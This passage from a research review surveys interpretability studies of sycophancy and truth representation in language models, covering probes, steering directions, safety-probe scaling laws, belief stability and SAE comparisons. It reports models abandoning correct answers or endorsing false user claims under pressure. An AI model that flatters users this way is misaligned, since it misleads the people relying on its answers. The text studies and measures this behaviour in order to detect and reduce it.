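Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions influence answers by steering the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%.

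The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. The test may also have favoured the specific directions, most of which came from factual data. The general direction came from both factual and sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. A test on replies to mistaken users could rank the directions differently.

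Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen2.5 models showed the same change only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly, which limits the size of the probes' weights, so the result depends partly on how the probe is trained.

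Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they didn't test whether reversing it reduces sycophancy. The opinion heads may also help explain the difference, since post-training roughly doubled the effect of the strongest ones.

Llama 70B gave in to the expert on 8.5% of questions. It gave in less often when it had been more confident in its first answer, and also when that answer was right. This behavioural result suggests that doubt about an answer can help predict agreement, although the truth score in the Hypocrisy Gap experiment predicted almost nothing.

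### One kind of sycophancy or two?

Results can also differ between models given the same test. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim but then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first stays neutral on a matter of opinion and then endorses the user's view.

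OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the first exchange of each conversation, and one of ten stock objections followed. The models being studied then wrote the second reply. GPT-5 labelled the results, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 labels. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of similar length.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Gemma | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
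| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The two kinds look similar in Gemma but much less so in Llama. Training on both kinds removed the problem, as with the joint probe for truth.

The effects of steering also differed between Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of +0.84, and each worked about equally well on both kinds, changing the rate of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. Steering with the matching direction changed Llama's factual sycophancy by 22 points and its opinion sycophancy by 59, while steering with the other direction changed them by 11 and 19 points.

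Using the two directions separately also reduced sycophancy in Llama more than combining them did. At settings that kept most replies usable, a combined direction lowered the rate to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions, while separate directions lowered it to 9% and 7%.

The probes use the activation at the end of the finished reply, so these experiments test whether agreement can be detected more than whether it can be predicted. The probes could partly rely on how the model phrases agreement. The steering results are better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. However, every user in the factual set was wrong, so the results don't show whether steering away from sycophancy would also make a model resist correct users.

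The contrast also comes from only two models, which differ in maker, size and training. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters, so it is too early to say that Gemma models in general have one kind of sycophancy and Llama models have two.

### Larger models and more labels

A probe may perform poorly because it was trained on too few labelled examples, even if the model represents the information. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the number of labels affects probe performance in 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and one million labels per probe.

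Their truth dataset contains pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The sentences cover 37 kinds of fact, from birthplaces to political parties. Many older datasets were unsuitable because probes nearly reached their best performance after only 32 examples.

They define a probe's error $E$ as 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, it falls to a floor that depends on the number of parameters $N$, in billions. With $D$ labels, the error is

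$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}.$$

For Qwen2.5 and a probe that uses every layer and token, $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3400$. The formula gives these AUROCs:

| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The formula is typically off by about 0.03. Doubling the size of a Qwen2.5 model multiplies the lowest achievable error by 0.86. This factor ranges from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3, so size helps much more in some families than in others. When Wu and Wei fitted the formula to a family's smaller models, it predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

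The best probe also depends on the amount of data. When probing for truth in Qwen2.5-32B, a simple probe on the last token did better than the larger probe with fewer than about 9,000 labels, and worse with more. The ranking of two methods at one sample size may therefore reverse at another.

Larger models may have clearer truth signals, but they have also learned more facts. If a small model never learned where Bruce Darnell served, no probe could recover a truth signal for that fact. Wu and Wei's results don't separate facts a model never learned from facts it learned but a probe can't detect. Testing only facts that every model answers correctly would help separate the two.

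They built a sycophancy dataset as well, but "sycophancy" has meant something different in each of the last three studies:

| Study | Counts as sycophantic | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | The model drops its earlier answer for an expert's | The expert names the model's earlier answer |
| Baez and colleagues | The model gives in after an objection | The model keeps its position |
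| Wu and Wei | The assistant agrees with a false claim | The assistant agrees with a true claim |

Only the middle comparison separates agreeing from refusing to agree. In the bottom row, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the user's claim is true, so the improvement with model size doesn't show that larger models have a clearer signal for giving in. The main experiments tested each probe on the task it was trained on, so they don't show whether probes transfer better between tasks in larger models.

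### What happens to claims that are neither true nor false?

Most truth probes learn from statements that are clearly true or false. Users also mention invented companies and places, and a probe must classify statements about these too. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how far such statements shift the boundary between "true" and "not true".

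The researchers used facts about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added two kinds of statement without a real-world truth value. Some came from familiar fiction, such as a claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others came from an earlier dataset and used names invented by a computer, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The researchers first trained a probe with both kinds labelled as not true. They then relabelled one kind as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many real truths it no longer accepted.

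In the first version, with 16 models, relabelling the made-up names changed up to 40% of the probe's classifications, while relabelling fiction changed at most 8.2%. In a later revision with 21 models, the median share of true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings, and made-up names did not always cause the largest change. These medians can't be compared directly with the earlier maximums, but the revision makes truth probes look considerably more stable.

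The revision also tested the models' own answers under comparable assumptions, and the answers changed far more. With made-up names, the models withdrew a median of about half of their judgements about cities, compared with 17% to 27% for fiction.

The small shifts in the probe don't show that the model's internal judgement stayed the same when its answer changed. Relabelling changes only the classifier, while the behavioural test changes the assumptions the model is given. To test whether the judgement stayed the same, researchers would have to apply the original probe while the model answers under the new assumptions.

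The distinction matters because many false premises, including many that Qwen accepted when they were part of a task, concern invented events. A probe that works on statements that put a city in the wrong country might behave differently on statements about a merger that never happened.

### Do less stable beliefs give way first?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) asked in a follow-up, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, whether a belief's relation to other beliefs predicts how a model responds when that belief is challenged. For example, a model might strongly accept "Oslo is in Norway" but not rule out "Oslo is in Sweden". The researchers expected such a belief to be more fragile than one without a plausible competitor.

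They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

where each $x$ is another statement that the model doesn't reject, and $t$ is the lowest probability that the probe gives to any statement it classes as believed. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P." A belief that stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 other statements has a stability of 0.88. That was also the typical average for cities, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

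One study paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. Each of 12 models judged a statement true or false, and a user then objected three times. The less stable beliefs shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic.

This is one of the few tests in which an internal measurement taken beforehand relates to what a model does under pressure. But the effect is small, with a median difference of one to three percentage points of probability per objection. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The combinations also share statements and model families, so the 36 results are not independent.

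"Movement" includes both gains and losses in confidence, even when the model's answer stays the same. The study therefore supports a link between stability and how much a model reacts, but it doesn't show that stability predicts which false claims it will reject. A difference-of-means probe gave less consistent results than the main method.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are appealing because people can inspect them one at a time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also make better probes, especially with little data. It used 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B and again with Llama-3.1-8B.

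For each dataset, the researchers selected the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic probe on those. They compared these SAE probes with other methods, including small neural networks and logistic probes on the model's ordinary activations. As someone would in practice, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve overall performance, whether labels were plentiful, scarce or unevenly divided between the classes. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes also did worse than logistic probes on ordinary activations.

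SAE probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. Combining SAE features across all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but that comparison gave only one side access to the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. (They ran the tests with several tokens on 60 of the datasets.)

SAE probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on French translations. Its readable label made it seem more general than it was. The Llama negation feature that fired less often in Vietnamese has a milder form of the same problem.

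One exception was a set of grammar judgements with many wrong labels, where a single SAE feature did better than the trained probes on the mislabelled sentences. This may be because the feature's direction was fixed before the researchers saw the labels, so the errors couldn't distort it. But ordinary probes could also help find such errors.

In another 2025 study, Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE features did better than ordinary activations on safety-related tasks. They combined features across tokens, while their ordinary probe used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that this result needn't conflict with Kantamneni's, because the studies also differ in their features and classifiers. The survey agrees that a stronger ordinary probe shrank the SAE advantage in Kantamneni's experiment, but cautions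 against attributing the whole disagreement to the number of tokens used.

SAE results on doubt and truth should be compared with those of an ordinary probe. The three SAE features that predicted Llama's errors did slightly worse than the entropy of its answers. SAEs may still be useful for seeing what a probe has detected or for choosing a feature for an intervention, since neither use requires them to classify better than probes.

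### Which links have held up?

Outside teams have retested only a few of the main results. In the table, "held" often means that one team found the same thing in several models, which is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

| Link | Models | Data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negation direction reverses a translation (Nguyen and colleagues) | Six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models | Short sentences in eight languages, plus natural text | Held across languages; untested on rejecting claims |
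| Truth probes work on negated facts (Poulis and colleagues) | Four models with 2–9 billion parameters | Facts, counting and arithmetic | Held in middle layers; reversed in early ones; often failed on harder tasks |
| Fact probes detect sycophantic lies (Ying and colleagues) | Mainly Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Science questions with expert users | Failed to transfer; joint training worked |
| Factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction (Baez and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B | Conversations with an objecting user | Held in Gemma; largely failed in Llama |
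| Doubt features differ from error features (Patel and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Multiple-choice exam questions | Doubt held in both; separate error features remain doubtful |
| An unknown-name feature makes a model decline | Gemma 2 2B | Questions about people, films, cities and songs | A second team replicated it with strong steering, but not at ordinary strength |
| Activations reveal a false premise | Five models with 2–14 billion parameters | SelfAware and CREPE questions | Partly transferred; predicting a correction remains untested |
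| A truth score predicts sycophantic agreement | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B | A standard sycophancy benchmark | Close to chance in all three |
| Opinion heads cause agreement | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Science questions and trivia | Held, though less concentrated outside Llama; untested when the user is right |
| Belief stability predicts movement under challenge (Dies and colleagues) | 12 open models | Cities, medicines and word meanings | Usually the expected direction; often statistically unclear; no outside replication |
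| Training on labelled falsehoods still implants them | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 | Invented claims with warnings | Held in the models' replies; untested in their activations |
| SAE probes beat ordinary probes (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 113 classification datasets | Failed on most datasets; some later comparisons favour SAEs |
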